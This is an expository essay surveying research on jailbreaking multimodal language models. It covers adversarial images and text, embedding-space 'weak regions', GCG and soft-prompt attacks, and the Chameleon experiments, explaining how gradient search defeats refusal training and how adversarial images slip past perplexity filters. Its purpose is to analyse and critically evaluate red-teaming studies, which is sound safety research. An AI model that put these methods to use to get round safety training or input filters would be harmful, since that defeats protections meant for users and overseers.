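# Weak regions in the embedding spaces of multimodal models: how adversarial images exposed them, and whether they can be mapped, measured or bounded

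## How images and text come to share one space

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, most often text and images, and usually answers in text. Assistants that describe a photograph or read a chart are examples. The network works only on numbers, so text and images must first become vectors (ordered lists of numbers). An embedding is the vector that a model uses internally to represent a piece of text or image. The embedding space is the set of all possible vectors of this size, including the many that no text or image produces.

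Developers train multimodal models to refuse harmful requests. Since 2023, researchers have used numerical search to build images that get past this training, in cases where similar searches over text often failed. One possible explanation is that the embedding space contains weak regions, some of which images may be able to reach but text cannot. A weak region is a set of embeddings from which a model produces output that its training should have prevented. The plausibility of this explanation depends on how images and text enter the space.

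### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory book on models of this kind, represents a text as a sequence t₁, t₂, …, tₙ in which every token comes from a finite vocabulary. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on an openly developed Swiss model, reports a text vocabulary of 131,072 entries.

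Each token in the vocabulary has a number, which selects one row of a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, and training sets its values. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) examined these embeddings in PaliGemma-3B, a small Google model. They found that the nearest neighbours of words such as "car" and "ocean" were mostly variants of the same word, with meaningless fragments a little further out. This is less order than popular accounts often describe, in which words with similar meanings end up close together.

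The network passes the rows through a stack of layers, which mix information between positions, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Safety training therefore works by making a refusal, such as "I can't help with that", a likely continuation of a harmful request. An adversarial input is optimised to make that refusal unlikely again.

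### An image through an encoder

An adapter-based model is a language model with a separate image encoder attached. The early and much-copied example is LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. Its encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The encoder divides the image into square patches, 576 of them in the account given by *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024), and computes one vector Z for each. A matrix W then converts these vectors to the length of a word embedding:

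H = W · Z

The resulting image vectors p₁, …, pₘ go in front of the embeddings of the user's text, e₁, …, eₙ, and the language model processes them as one sequence. The image vectors are often called visual tokens, which is confusing because they don't come from a vocabulary and can take any value that the encoder and W can produce.

Liu and colleagues first trained only W, using 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that the language model would predict the captions well. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning about images. They list no category of refusals among these examples, so any caution the model showed towards images had to carry over mostly from the language model's earlier training on text.

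This procedure does not require image vectors to land on or near rows of the text table, and in LLaVA-1.5 they land far away. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the model's vectors for 5,000 image-caption pairs. Text vectors had lengths of roughly 0.3 to 1, and image vectors had lengths of 10 to 1,000. The directions also differ. Shanbhag and colleagues cite earlier work in which projected image features start out nearly at right angles to the text embeddings.

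Image vectors still carry meaning for the language model despite this separation. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens in 15 models with rows of the text table, and the nearest rows described the image patch in only 32% of cases. The share rose to 68% when the same tokens were compared with vectors that the language model computes in its inner layers while processing whole sentences. Image vectors seem to enter the model already resembling these partly processed text vectors, in regions that text does not occupy at the input.

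### An image through a codebook

Developers of fused models instead train them from the start on text and images together, after converting both into one sequence of tokens. The standard example is Meta's Chameleon, from 2024. According to *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on it, Chameleon's image tokenizer turns a picture of 512 × 512 pixels into 1,024 tokens. Each token comes from a codebook of 8,192 entries, which are part of a shared vocabulary of 65,536.

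To convert an image into tokens, an encoder first computes a vector hᵢ for each part of the image. The tokenizer then compares hᵢ with every entry in the codebook, keeps the number of the nearest one, and discards hᵢ. The language model looks that number up in its own embedding matrix, just as it does for a word. Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues (2025) use the same arrangement in *FuseLIP*, a model for image and text retrieval, and specify that the text tokens and image tokens do not overlap, so images and text use different rows of the same embedding matrix.

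How much of the image survives depends partly on the size of the codebook. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) compares tokenizers of one family and reports that a standard error score for reconstructed images falls from 2.24 with 1,024 entries to 1.87 with 8,192. Codebooks have since grown. Apertus 1.5 has 131,072 image codes, sixteen times as many as Chameleon. It began as a text-only model, so it is not strictly a fused model, but images enter it in the same way.

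The two routes no longer cover every design. Xu and colleagues point to Gemma 4 12B, a Google model that has no separate encoder and projects raw image patches straight into the embedding space. For any model, the argument about weak regions depends on whether it has a codebook between the pixels and the embeddings.

### Why pixels are easier to search than words

Gradient descent is the usual method for adjusting a great many numbers towards a goal. It needs a loss, a single number that is small when the output is close to the desired one. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes when any one adjustable number moves slightly, and the list of all these rates is the gradient. The method moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

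x_new = x_old − α · (gradient of the loss at x_old)

Here α sets the step size. Developers use such steps to train a model's weights, the numbers inside the network. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead.

Continuous optimisation, which follows the gradient in small steps, works well on images. A colour picture of 336 × 336 pixels has 338,688 brightness values, and one backward calculation through the network gives the gradient for all of them. In an adapter-based model the embeddings change smoothly as the pixels change, so a small step has roughly the effect the gradient predicts. Stored images allow only 256 levels per value, but these are fine enough to make little difference.

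Text cannot be changed by small amounts, because it is made of discrete tokens whose ID numbers have no meaningful order. An attacker can still compute the gradient at a token's embedding to find which direction to move the vector. But no token may have an embedding at the new position, and the nearest one may be so far away that the gradient no longer predicts its effect. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr et al., 2023) gives this as the reason ordinary gradient descent is unlikely to work on text. An attacker therefore has to swap tokens and test the results, using the gradient as a rough guide at most.

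A codebook creates the same difficulty for images. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, describe the codebook as dividing the encoder's output space into cells, one for each entry. As long as hᵢ stays inside its cell, the code does not change, the model receives the same input and the gradient is zero. When hᵢ crosses a boundary, the code changes abruptly. The attacker therefore has no gradient to follow, but the image may still be easy to disturb, because a small change can push a vector near a boundary into another cell. Xu and colleagues found that running their encoder in lower-precision arithmetic to gain speed would have changed 7% of the codes. Attackers can also get around the missing gradient. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, restored a usable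 gradient on Chameleon by replacing the tokenizer with a smooth approximation.

All of this assumes white-box access, which means having the model's weights and therefore its gradients. Most users of commercial assistants have only black-box access, which means they see only the outputs. They would have to search by trial and error, or optimise an input on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the commercial model.

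Researchers report the results of such experiments as an attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the adversarial input gets the unwanted output. The rate depends on how they decide which outputs are unwanted, so the same rate in two papers can describe quite different behaviour. Carlini and colleagues looked for words from a list of toxic terms, while Rando and colleagues had other language models judge the responses.

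### Three sets: V, T and I

Fix a model, a harmful request and a rule for what counts as unwanted output. The request stays in the input as ordinary text, and the attacker may fill some further positions. Every way of filling them with vectors is one point in a very large space. Three sets of points matter:

- **V** contains the embeddings that produce the unwanted output. A weak region is V or some connected part of it.
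- **T** contains the embeddings that text can reach. With N vocabulary entries and n free positions it has at most Nⁿ points, a huge number but a finite one, with gaps between the points.
- **I** contains the embeddings that images can reach.

An adversarial text is a point in both V and T, and an adversarial image is a point in both V and I. In its strongest form, the claim that images expose weaknesses that text misses means that V intersects I but not T.

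A two-dimensional example shows how images can reach an unwanted region that text cannot. Suppose text can reach only points with whole-number coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 1), while images can reach every point whose coordinates both lie between 1.2 and 4. Let V, the region that produces the unwanted output, be a disc of radius 0.4 around (1.5, 1.5). The four nearest text points are all about 0.71 from the centre, so no text produces that output. An image can start at (3, 2). If the loss is the squared distance to the centre, gradient descent with α = 0.25 moves it to (2.25, 1.75) and then to (1.875, 1.625), which is 0.395 from the centre and inside V.

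If the radius of V grows to 0.8, the four text points fall inside and text succeeds as well. The outcome depends on how large V is compared with the gaps in T, and a diagram of the model shows neither. Real spaces have thousands of dimensions per position, and T contains so many points that some may well lie in V without any known search finding them. A failed text search could therefore mean that V contains no points of T, or that it does and the search was too weak to find them. Many of the disagreements in this field come from assuming the first explanation when the evidence fits both.

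A codebook limits which points images can reach. Suppose that in the same plane they can reach only three codes, at (1.2, 2.4), (2.6, 1.3) and (3.3, 3.1). The image that had arrived at (1.875, 1.625) now moves to the nearest code, (2.6, 1.3). All three codes are outside V, so no image succeeds. With a fourth code at (1.7, 1.6), one would. In a fused model I is a finite set of code sequences, just as T is a finite set of token sequences. Chameleon has at most 8,192¹⁰²⁴ image sequences, about 10⁴⁰⁰⁷, and up to about 10⁴⁸⁷³ text sequences of the same length, drawn from the rest of the vocabulary. Images therefore lose their obvious advantage, that they could move smoothly through the gaps between words. They may keep a smaller one, because image codes have their own rows in the table and reach points that text cannot. Only experiments can settle whether any of those points lie in V.

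The debate about weak regions is then about three questions. The first is whether searching with images finds parts of V that even a better text search would miss, or just finds the same parts sooner. The second is whether researchers can map V systematically instead of collecting single points from successful attacks. The third is whether they can measure the size of V or how far an input can push the model's output, or at least prove a bound on either.

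## The original claim: images succeed where text search fails

The idea that images expose weaknesses that text searches miss goes back to experiments Carlini and colleagues published in June 2023. They wanted to know whether safety training holds up against inputs optimised to defeat it, rather than ordinary harmful requests. Their text attacks had little success against the safety-trained chat model they tested, while their image attacks succeeded on every attempt against every system. Much of their paper discusses how to interpret this difference, since a text attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak.

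### Text attacks on a chat model

The text experiments used two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA. ARCA searches over tokens directly, while GBDA turns the choice of tokens into a continuous problem, applies gradient descent, and converts the result back to real tokens. Each attack could add up to 30 tokens to the user's side of a harmless conversation, and it succeeded if the model then produced a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could not change the markers that the chat software puts after the user's message, so the added tokens had to influence the reply without directly preceding it.

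The main target was Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. ARCA never exceeded 8% on it, and GBDA never exceeded 1%. On GPT-2, an older model with no safety training, ARCA reached 84%.

Safety training probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Carlini and colleagues also tested a version of LLaMA that had learned to chat without any safety training. ARCA succeeded on it in 61% of cases when its tokens came after the user's question, but in only 2% when they came before. Safety training can't explain the 2%, so a weak search is the more likely reason.

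### A test with guaranteed solutions

To find out how weak the attacks were, Carlini and colleagues built test cases known to have a solution. They started with a fragment of text that GPT-2 nearly always continues with the same token, as it continues "Barack" with "Obama". They put many token sequences in front of the fragment and recorded what GPT-2 produced each time. When there were too many sequences to try them all, they drew a million at random.

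A few sequences led to something else. If the text before "Barack" contains an opening bracket, for instance, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead of continuing with "Obama". The researchers targeted the least likely of these outcomes, which had a frequency of about one in a million. A brute-force search had already found a sequence that produced it, so every case had at least one answer of the permitted length. The attacks had to find that answer or another that worked. When they mostly failed, the researchers gave them extra tokens.

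| Tokens allowed | Cases solved by brute force | Cases solved by ARCA | Cases solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

These scores are poor. If one sequence in a million works, a million random guesses will include a working one about 63% of the time. Enough random guesses would have beaten both attacks, even though the attacks were allowed ten times as many tokens.

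The targets were harmless words, and the tests used only GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation. Carlini and colleagues argued that this made the tests easier for the attacks, since GPT-2 is easier to attack than a chat model with safety training. That seems right, so the failures of ARCA and GBDA on Vicuna are almost no evidence about whether any text would work.

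### Images on four adapter-based systems

The image experiments kept the same kind of toxic phrases and conversations, but the attack optimised a picture, using gradient descent on the pixels. It had a 100% success rate on all four models tested: LLaVA, two versions of a similar system called MiniGPT-4, and LLaMA-Adapter.

They also measured distortion, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Each attack started from random noise, so the distortion is how far the pixels had to move from that noise before the attack worked. The mean was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others and conclude that small design decisions can make that much difference to how easy an attack is. The other models' means are only 3 to 4.5 times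 LLaVA's, so it is unclear where the tenfold figure comes from. Design clearly made some difference, but an adversarial image exists whether the change it needs is large or small.

MiniGPT-4 is probably the most informative of these systems because its results can be compared with the text experiments. Its developers attached an image encoder to Vicuna and left Vicuna's weights unchanged. LLaVA's developers trained Vicuna further along with the projection, which may have weakened some of its refusals, but that can't explain the MiniGPT-4 result. Vicuna had resisted at least 92% of the text attacks, yet in MiniGPT-4 the attacks using vectors computed from an image succeeded every time. LLaMA-Adapter is weaker evidence about the embedding space because it adds image information inside the network rather than as a sequence of vectors at the input.

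The comparison between text and images was uneven. The text attacks had 30 tokens and the image attacks had a whole picture, so images offered more room as well as a smoother search. The scoring was also crude, since any output containing the toxic phrase counted as a success. In one text case, Vicuna's output contained swearing at the user followed by an explanation that it was a joke. Carlini and colleagues also got longer harmful replies with images, though they describe the advice in one as rather poor.

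### From the experiments to the conjecture

The consequences are easier to see with the three sets defined earlier: V (embeddings that produce the unwanted output), T (embeddings that text can reach) and I (embeddings that images can reach).

In a typical adapter-based model, a picture affects the language model only through the vectors that the encoder and projection produce. If a picture gets the unwanted output, its vectors are in V. The image experiments therefore prove that V intersects I, at least for the models tested and for this definition of unwanted output. A single success is enough to prove this, regardless of how good the search was.

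The GPT-2 tests show that the search methods ARCA and GBDA usually miss solutions that exist. This removes the main reason for thinking that Vicuna was safe from text attacks, but it isn't evidence that Vicuna was vulnerable to them.

We can infer from these results that harmful text exists only if we assume that a V large enough for an image to enter is also large enough to contain a point of T. Neither experiment tests this assumption. It fails in the previous section's grid example, where V is a disc of radius 0.4 that an image can reach but that contains no text point. Adding a weak text search to that example would reproduce both experimental findings, even though the example contains no harmful text.

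Carlini and colleagues conjectured that an improved text attack "may be able to induce harmful output in an otherwise aligned language model". They gave two reasons, which make the conjecture more plausible but do not prove it. Vectors found through images already make language models produce harmful output, and the text attacks of the time could not find solutions that were known to exist.

One weaker version of the conjecture was already known to be true. As the paper mentions, people had been talking chatbots into harmful answers by hand since the early days of ChatGPT, so for some models and some requests V certainly contained text. It was still an open question whether a computer could reliably find such text for a target that somebody else had chosen.

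### A better text search

The answer came a month later, when *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a text attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Carlini and Nasr also co-wrote this paper, which cites the previous month's failed searches as an example of how hard the problem had been.

GCG adds some tokens to the end of a request and improves them by repeated swaps. For every position it uses the gradient to estimate what would happen to the loss if another token from the vocabulary stood there:

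change in loss ≈ gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

This estimate is often wrong because tokens lie far apart, so GCG uses it only to shortlist promising swaps. It then runs the model to compute the true loss for a random sample of the shortlist and keeps the best swap. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, works in nearly the same way but picks one position in advance at each step, whereas GCG considers all of them. Zou and colleagues call this difference a seemingly minor change.

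It had a large effect. In the hardest test, the attack had to make a model produce an exact harmful string, 16 tokens long on average. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna and 57% on Llama-2, a Meta model with heavier safety training. AutoPrompt reached 25% and 3%. GBDA and PEZ, which both work through continuous embeddings, scored zero on both models. In an easier test, the model only had to make a reasonable attempt at a harmful request. A single piece of text, optimised on 25 such requests, worked on 98% of new requests for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2.

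The exact-string test is the more trustworthy of the two because it doesn't require judging whether a reply is harmful. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), for example, judged this by counting a reply as a successful attack if it contained none of a list of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a useless answer could pass.

The two papers set different tasks, so 88% can't be compared directly with ARCA's 8%. But both papers ran GBDA on Vicuna, and it had almost no success in either, so GCG's success evidently wasn't due to easy strings. Each of GCG's successes is a point in both V and T, so the conjecture was correct for Vicuna and Llama-2, and confirming it took little more than a better way of choosing swaps. GCG did not reach 43% of the strings on Llama-2, but this doesn't show that no text prompt can produce them, just as the failed attacks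 on Vicuna a month earlier didn't show that for Vicuna.

Even after GCG, text remained harder to attack than images. In April 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* still described attacks like GCG as much slower and less reliable than those on vision models, and not significantly better than attacks that don't use gradients.

### Searching the embeddings directly

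If images work because they reach embeddings that text does not, then an attacker with white-box access should be able to skip the image and the encoder and optimise the embedding vectors directly. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* had already suggested this in October 2023, and called such attacks "considerably more powerful" than those on discrete text, at least for now.

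In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on four open text-only models (Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard). They kept the weights fixed, left the harmful request as ordinary text, and optimised a few added vectors. The vectors could have any length and did not have to match any token.

When the researchers optimised vectors for each request separately, the attack succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests, with the lowest rate for Vicuna with only one free vector. They counted a request as broken if any attempt during the optimisation succeeded, which favours the attack. When they looked only at the first moment Llama-2 began to comply, the rate was 68.5% in one configuration. They also scored success by the absence of refusal phrases and did not check whether the answers were correct, although a separate classifier rated the replies of three of the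 four models as significantly more toxic under attack.

The search took nine steps on average to get a compliant opening. Schwinn and colleagues put this at four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on text, but they relied on other people's published results and did not run the attacks under the same conditions. Even if their figure is too high by a factor of 100, the search would still be about 100 times faster.

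They found similar weaknesses outside safety training. One of their models had been further trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and it answered only 3.6% of questions about them correctly. Optimised vectors raised this to 30.9%, close to the original model's 34.5%.

All of this happened without an image encoder, so the weakness must be in the language model itself. An encoder lets users put unusual vectors into the model, but only those in I, the vectors that some picture produces. A direct search can use any vector, so with the same number of positions it can in principle do everything that an image can. These experiments show that V is easy to reach when the search is unrestricted. They don't show whether V contains text, and the vectors they find can't help answer that unless someone can turn them back into words.

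### From embeddings back to words

The obvious way to do this is to find a point in V by continuous optimisation and then take the nearest text. GBDA and PEZ both optimise continuous vectors and then convert the result back to text, and both failed completely on Zou and colleagues' exact strings.

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) gives a geometric reason. An adversarial embedding stops working if it is changed by more than a certain amount, and the nearest tokens are often farther away than that. Similarly, in the grid example, the image ended just inside V, but the nearest text point, (2, 2), is outside it.

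Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report much better results in *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality*. They gave Llama-2 an image encoder, optimised an image, converted the resulting vectors into words, and tested those words on Llama-2 without the encoder. They sorted harmful requests into nine categories and compared their texts with those from GCG and PEZ. PEZ scored zero throughout. On new requests from the same category as the search, their texts did better than GCG's in six categories, about equally well in two and worse in one. The search took 0.37 hours per category, against 11.2 hours for GCG. On requests from other categories the advantage disappeared, and GCG did better in five of the nine.

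Niu and colleagues attribute their success to the encoder's training. They argue that because the encoder learned to match pictures with captions, it keeps the optimised vectors close to real tokens, so little is lost when the vectors are converted back into text. If this were right, images would lead to parts of V that text can also reach.

But the evidence for the explanation is weak. It consists of an average cosine similarity between the vectors before and after conversion, which they give as 0.47 for freely optimised vectors and 5.02 for their own. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the second number is either a mistake or a different quantity. The explanation also fits badly with the measurements by Qi and colleagues described earlier, in which the image vectors of LLaVA-1.5 lay far from the text embeddings.

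The converted texts also worked slightly more often than the pictures they came from, at 85% against 80% on new requests. If each text were an imperfect copy of a point in V, it should work less often. A simpler explanation is that the method produces several candidate texts where GCG produces one, which gives it more chances to succeed. Testing the same number of randomly assembled texts would help separate the two explanations. The study adds to the evidence that V contains text for Llama-2, which GCG had already established, but it is much less convincing as evidence that image embeddings lie close to that text.

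### How far text search had come by 2026

*The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) notes that simple algorithms requiring little computation have long broken defences for image classifiers far more effectively than any human could. But it found that automated text attacks on language models were slow, needed a lot of computation and tuning, and routinely did worse than experts working by trial and error. *Position* (February 2025), which argues that research on attacks against language models has stopped making progress, had already reached the same conclusion.

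Like brute force on GPT-2, these comparisons show whether an optimiser fails when a solution is known to exist. If a person writes a text that works, V contains text for that request, and an optimiser that finds none has missed it. By this standard, text search was still unreliable two years after GCG.

In June 2026, *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) reported a more controlled comparison of 14 text optimisers, each run with the same compute limit on four open models, the newest of them Google's Gemma 4. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked the methods by how far each had reduced the loss. The best, a variant of GCG called PAL, had an average rank of about 3, and GCG itself about 4.5, a gap just large enough to be statistically significant. GBDA and PEZ were again among the weaker methods. These ranks don't measure how often any method succeeds, though the order was much the same when the methods were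 ranked by the harmfulness of the replies.

One version of PAL, which replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5, roughly level with GCG. PAL did clearly better with its gradient, but a text search can remain competitive without one because it progresses mostly by trying out swaps and keeping the good ones. In a picture with hundreds of thousands of brightness values, a search without the gradient would have almost no guidance on what to change. Text optimisers therefore get only a little use out of the gradient, which is what makes image attacks so quick.

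Text optimisers could also still get much better. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design better ones, starting from more than 30 existing methods. The task was to make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens in a row. As in the GPT-2 tests, a solution is known to exist, because the attacker has more than ten tokens to work with and could ask the model to repeat the sequence.

The researchers first tuned 25 of the older methods automatically, with 100 trials for each. The best of these brought the loss down to 1.41 and then stalled. The agents' best method, made mostly by recombining parts of known methods and adjusting their settings, reached a loss about ten times lower. The new methods also did better than the old ones against two models built for safety or security. But only one of the AI models used in the project came up with the idea of asking for a repetition, which would occur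 to most people within a minute. The tuned optimisers of 2026 could thus still miss an obvious solution, even though the problem involved no refusals.

### Optimisers and geometry

Carlini and colleagues found that text attacks failed on Vicuna while image attacks succeeded. This contrast was largely due to the limits of the optimisers available in early 2023. Text that produced harmful output did exist, and a modest improvement in the search was enough to find it. The 2023 results therefore don't prove that only images can reach V, at least for the models on which GCG has worked.

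Better optimisers have not removed the other part, which concerns the shape of the space. Parts of V lie between the points of T, and gradient descent reaches them quickly because it can stop anywhere. V can come very close to ordinary text without including it. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports effective changes to a prompt's embeddings that are too small to alter its visible text. On the grid, this corresponds to a point of V that rounds to (1, 1), although (1, 1) itself is harmless. No text search can use such a point, however good the search becomes. It has to look for a different part of V that contains text.

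The geometry therefore explains why text attacks take more computation and why rounding an embedding to the nearest words so often fails. It does not show that the other parts of V are missing. For a particular request on a recent model, V might still contain no text at all, but failed searches can't establish this. Brute force can't either, because a vocabulary of 131,072, like that of Apertus 1.5, gives about 10¹⁵³ sequences of 30 tokens. Brute force worked on GPT-2 because Carlini and colleagues had picked targets that about one sequence in a million would produce.

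Researchers can fairly compare searches for adversarial images and adversarial text by using the same model, the same requests and the strongest method available for each. Most experiments in 2023 and 2024 changed several of these at once. Rando and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison when they ran both GCG and optimised images on the fused model Chameleon.

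## Image and text search compared on a fused model

In October 2024, Rando and colleagues published a comparison of text and image attacks on Chameleon-7B, the smaller of Meta's two Chameleon models. For each of 80 harmful requests, they used GCG to find an adversarial text and gradient descent to find an adversarial image. Both searches had the same target model and objective, which removes most of the problems with the 2023 comparison. The difference in length remains a problem, because an image fills 1,024 positions in Chameleon's input, about fifty times as many as the text search could use.

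For the image search, the researchers replaced Chameleon's tokenizer with a smooth substitute that gradients can pass through, and their best-known results are for this modified model. When they restored the real tokenizer, the images performed much worse and text outperformed them.

### How a stand-in restores the gradient

Let x be the pixels, h the encoder's vectors and e the embeddings that the language model looks up for the chosen codes. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss L with respect to the pixels is a product:

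∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂e · ∂e/∂h · ∂h/∂x

The tokenizer's factor, ∂e/∂h, is zero inside every cell of the codebook, so the whole product is zero there, even though the factors for the language model (∂L/∂e) and the encoder (∂h/∂x) are usable.

Tokenizer developers have the same problem because they also train with gradients. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) dealt with it by copying the gradient from one side of the lookup to the other, a method called the straight-through estimator, which is still in use. *Generalized Radius and Integrated Codebook Transforms for Differentiable Vector Quantization* (2026) lists it among several kinds of workaround, along with smooth approximations of the lookup.

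Rando and colleagues used smooth approximations, in two versions. One converts h directly into an embedding:

e = g(h)

Here g is a smooth function whose output need not match the embedding of any image code. I call the results free-embedding images.

The other version keeps the codebook but softens the choice. It computes a weighted average of the embeddings E₁, …, E_K of all the image codes:

e = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + w_K E_K

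The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The real tokenizer is the extreme case, with one weight at 1 and the rest at 0. These mixture images can therefore produce embeddings between the codes, but not far outside them.

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the image codes were at (1.2, 2.4), (2.6, 1.3) and (3.3, 3.1), and V was a disc around (1.5, 1.5). Suppose its radius is 0.6, so that no code is inside. A free embedding can be placed at the centre. A mixture must stay within the triangle formed by the three codes, but it can still reach V: 55% of (1.2, 2.4) and 45% of (2.6, 1.3) gives (1.83, 1.905), which is 0.52 from the centre. Both searches therefore succeed as long as the stand-in is installed. The real tokenizer would give all the weight to one code, which would be outside V.

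If there is a fourth code at (1.7, 1.6), a mixture can put nearly all its weight there. The real tokenizer would hardly move that point, so the attack would still work. Counting the attacks that still work after real tokenization therefore tests whether the search found points that images can really reach.

### Results with the stand-in installed

The table gives the success rates and the number of requests out of 80 that each implies. The column for unseen requests comes from a separate experiment, discussed below.

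| Search | Optimised for each request | Real tokenizer restored | Unseen requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-embedding images | 70.0% (56) | 0% (0) | 72.5% (58) |
| Mixture images | 71.3% (57) | 47.5% (38) | 53.8% (43) |
| Text (GCG) | 63.8% (51) | not applicable | 50.0% (40) |

With inputs optimised for each request, images appear to have a small lead, but it is too small to mean much. If two methods have the same true success rate p, the difference between their observed rates on n requests each has a standard error of

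√(2p(1 − p)/n)

For 57 and 51 successes, p is about 0.675 and the standard error is 7.4 percentage points, close to the observed difference of 7.5 points. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. Both methods were tested on the same requests, so a request-by-request comparison would be more sensitive, but it can't be made from the totals alone.

The two searches differed more clearly in computation. Rando and colleagues estimate that the image search needed about a third as much as the text search, although it adjusted about fifty times as many positions. This agrees with the earlier experiments on adapter-based models, where the most reliable advantage of images was the speed of continuous optimisation.

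### Results with the real tokenizer

When Rando and colleagues removed the stand-in, free-embedding images worked on none of the 80 requests, so their true success rate without it is unlikely to be above about 4%. All 56 successes with the stand-in had depended on vectors that Chameleon's own tokenizer never produces.

Let S be the set of embeddings that the free-embedding stand-in can produce. The 56 successes prove that V intersects S, but not that it intersects I, the set of embeddings that images can reach, because most of S lies outside I. Schwinn and colleagues' experiments on text-only models had the same limitation. Although the free-embedding attack adjusts pixels, it is closer to a direct search over embeddings than to an attack with images.

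Mixture images did much better. They still worked on 38 requests with the real tokenizer, two thirds of their earlier total. The unmodified model turns each of these images into codes in the usual way, then produces the unwanted output. So V intersects I for Chameleon, and a codebook alone does not keep images out of weak regions.

Text search nevertheless succeeded on 51 requests, 13 more than image search. That gap is 16.3 points, or 2.1 standard errors, and chance would produce one as large about 4% of the time. This is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence that text search worked better than image search on the unmodified model. Image search still took less computation. If it took one third as much as text search on every request, it took a bit less than half as much per success.

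The strongest form of the original claim was that, for some requests, images can reach parts of V and no text can. These totals can't show whether that is true, because GCG failed on 29 requests and the 38 successful images could cover any number of those, from none to all. Even if they covered all 29, a stronger text search might succeed on some of them, as GCG did on models where ARCA and GBDA had failed.

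Images could also achieve more than 47.5%, judging by *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). That paper studied image classifiers whose defences blocked the gradient, and it recommended using a smooth stand-in only for the backward calculation and keeping the real component for the forward one. The gradient is then slightly wrong, but the search always uses the real system's output. Using the stand-in in both directions was many times less effective against one defence and did not work at all against another. Rando and colleagues' headline results use the stand-in in both directions, which may help explain why many of the images failed on the real system.

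This also limits what we can conclude from the 0%. The points found by the free-embedding search stop working when mapped back to the codebook, but working code sequences may still exist nearby. For at least 38 requests, the mixture images prove that some exist somewhere.

The comparison still isolates the effect of the codebook. With the stand-in, Chameleon receives images as vectors that vary smoothly with the pixels, much as an adapter-based model does, whereas the real tokenizer gives it only codes. The language model, the requests and the pictures are the same in both cases, so the drop from 70.0% to zero, or from 71.3% to 47.5%, must come from the codebook. Adapter-based models have no codebook step, so they have nothing to cause a similar drop.

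Free-embedding images are useless to an attacker who can only send pictures to a deployed model, because they work only if the model's tokenizer is replaced. An attacker who can replace it already controls the model and has easier ways to remove its refusals.

### Requests that the search had not seen

An attacker might prefer one image or text that works on many requests, so Rando and colleagues optimised inputs on some requests and tested them on 80 others. Free-embedding images succeeded on 72.5% of the test requests, and text succeeded on 50.0%.

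Sampling error is unlikely to explain this gap of 22.5 points (58 successes against 40), which has a standard error of 7.7. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 300 repetitions. This calculation accounts only for the choice of requests, and there is some further uncertainty because another run of either search might have produced a better or worse input.

The bigger problem is that the 72.5% reported by Rando and colleagues was almost certainly measured on a Chameleon modified with the stand-in, so it should not be read as the success rate of ordinary image files. They do not specify in their table whether the stand-in was installed, but images of the same kind never worked without it when they were optimised for individual requests.

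Mixture images, which stay closer to real codes, succeeded on 53.8% of unseen requests, or 43 against 40 for text, a difference well within sampling error. This figure, too, must be either a result for the stand-in or an even better result for the real tokenizer. The result suggests that most of the advantage on new requests came from the freedom to leave the codebook. Mixture images also had fifty times as many positions to fill as text, so they should have shared the advantage if it had come from length.

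### Perplexity

Adversarial text often looks like gibberish, which makes it fairly easy to filter. The usual filter measures perplexity, which is high when a model finds a sequence hard to predict. For tokens t₁, …, tₙ it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) )

A fused model can compute perplexity for images as well as text, since it treats image codes as tokens. Rando and colleagues found that their adversarial images had lower perplexity than benign images. A filter that rejects inputs with unusually high perplexity would accept the adversarial images and reject some benign ones.

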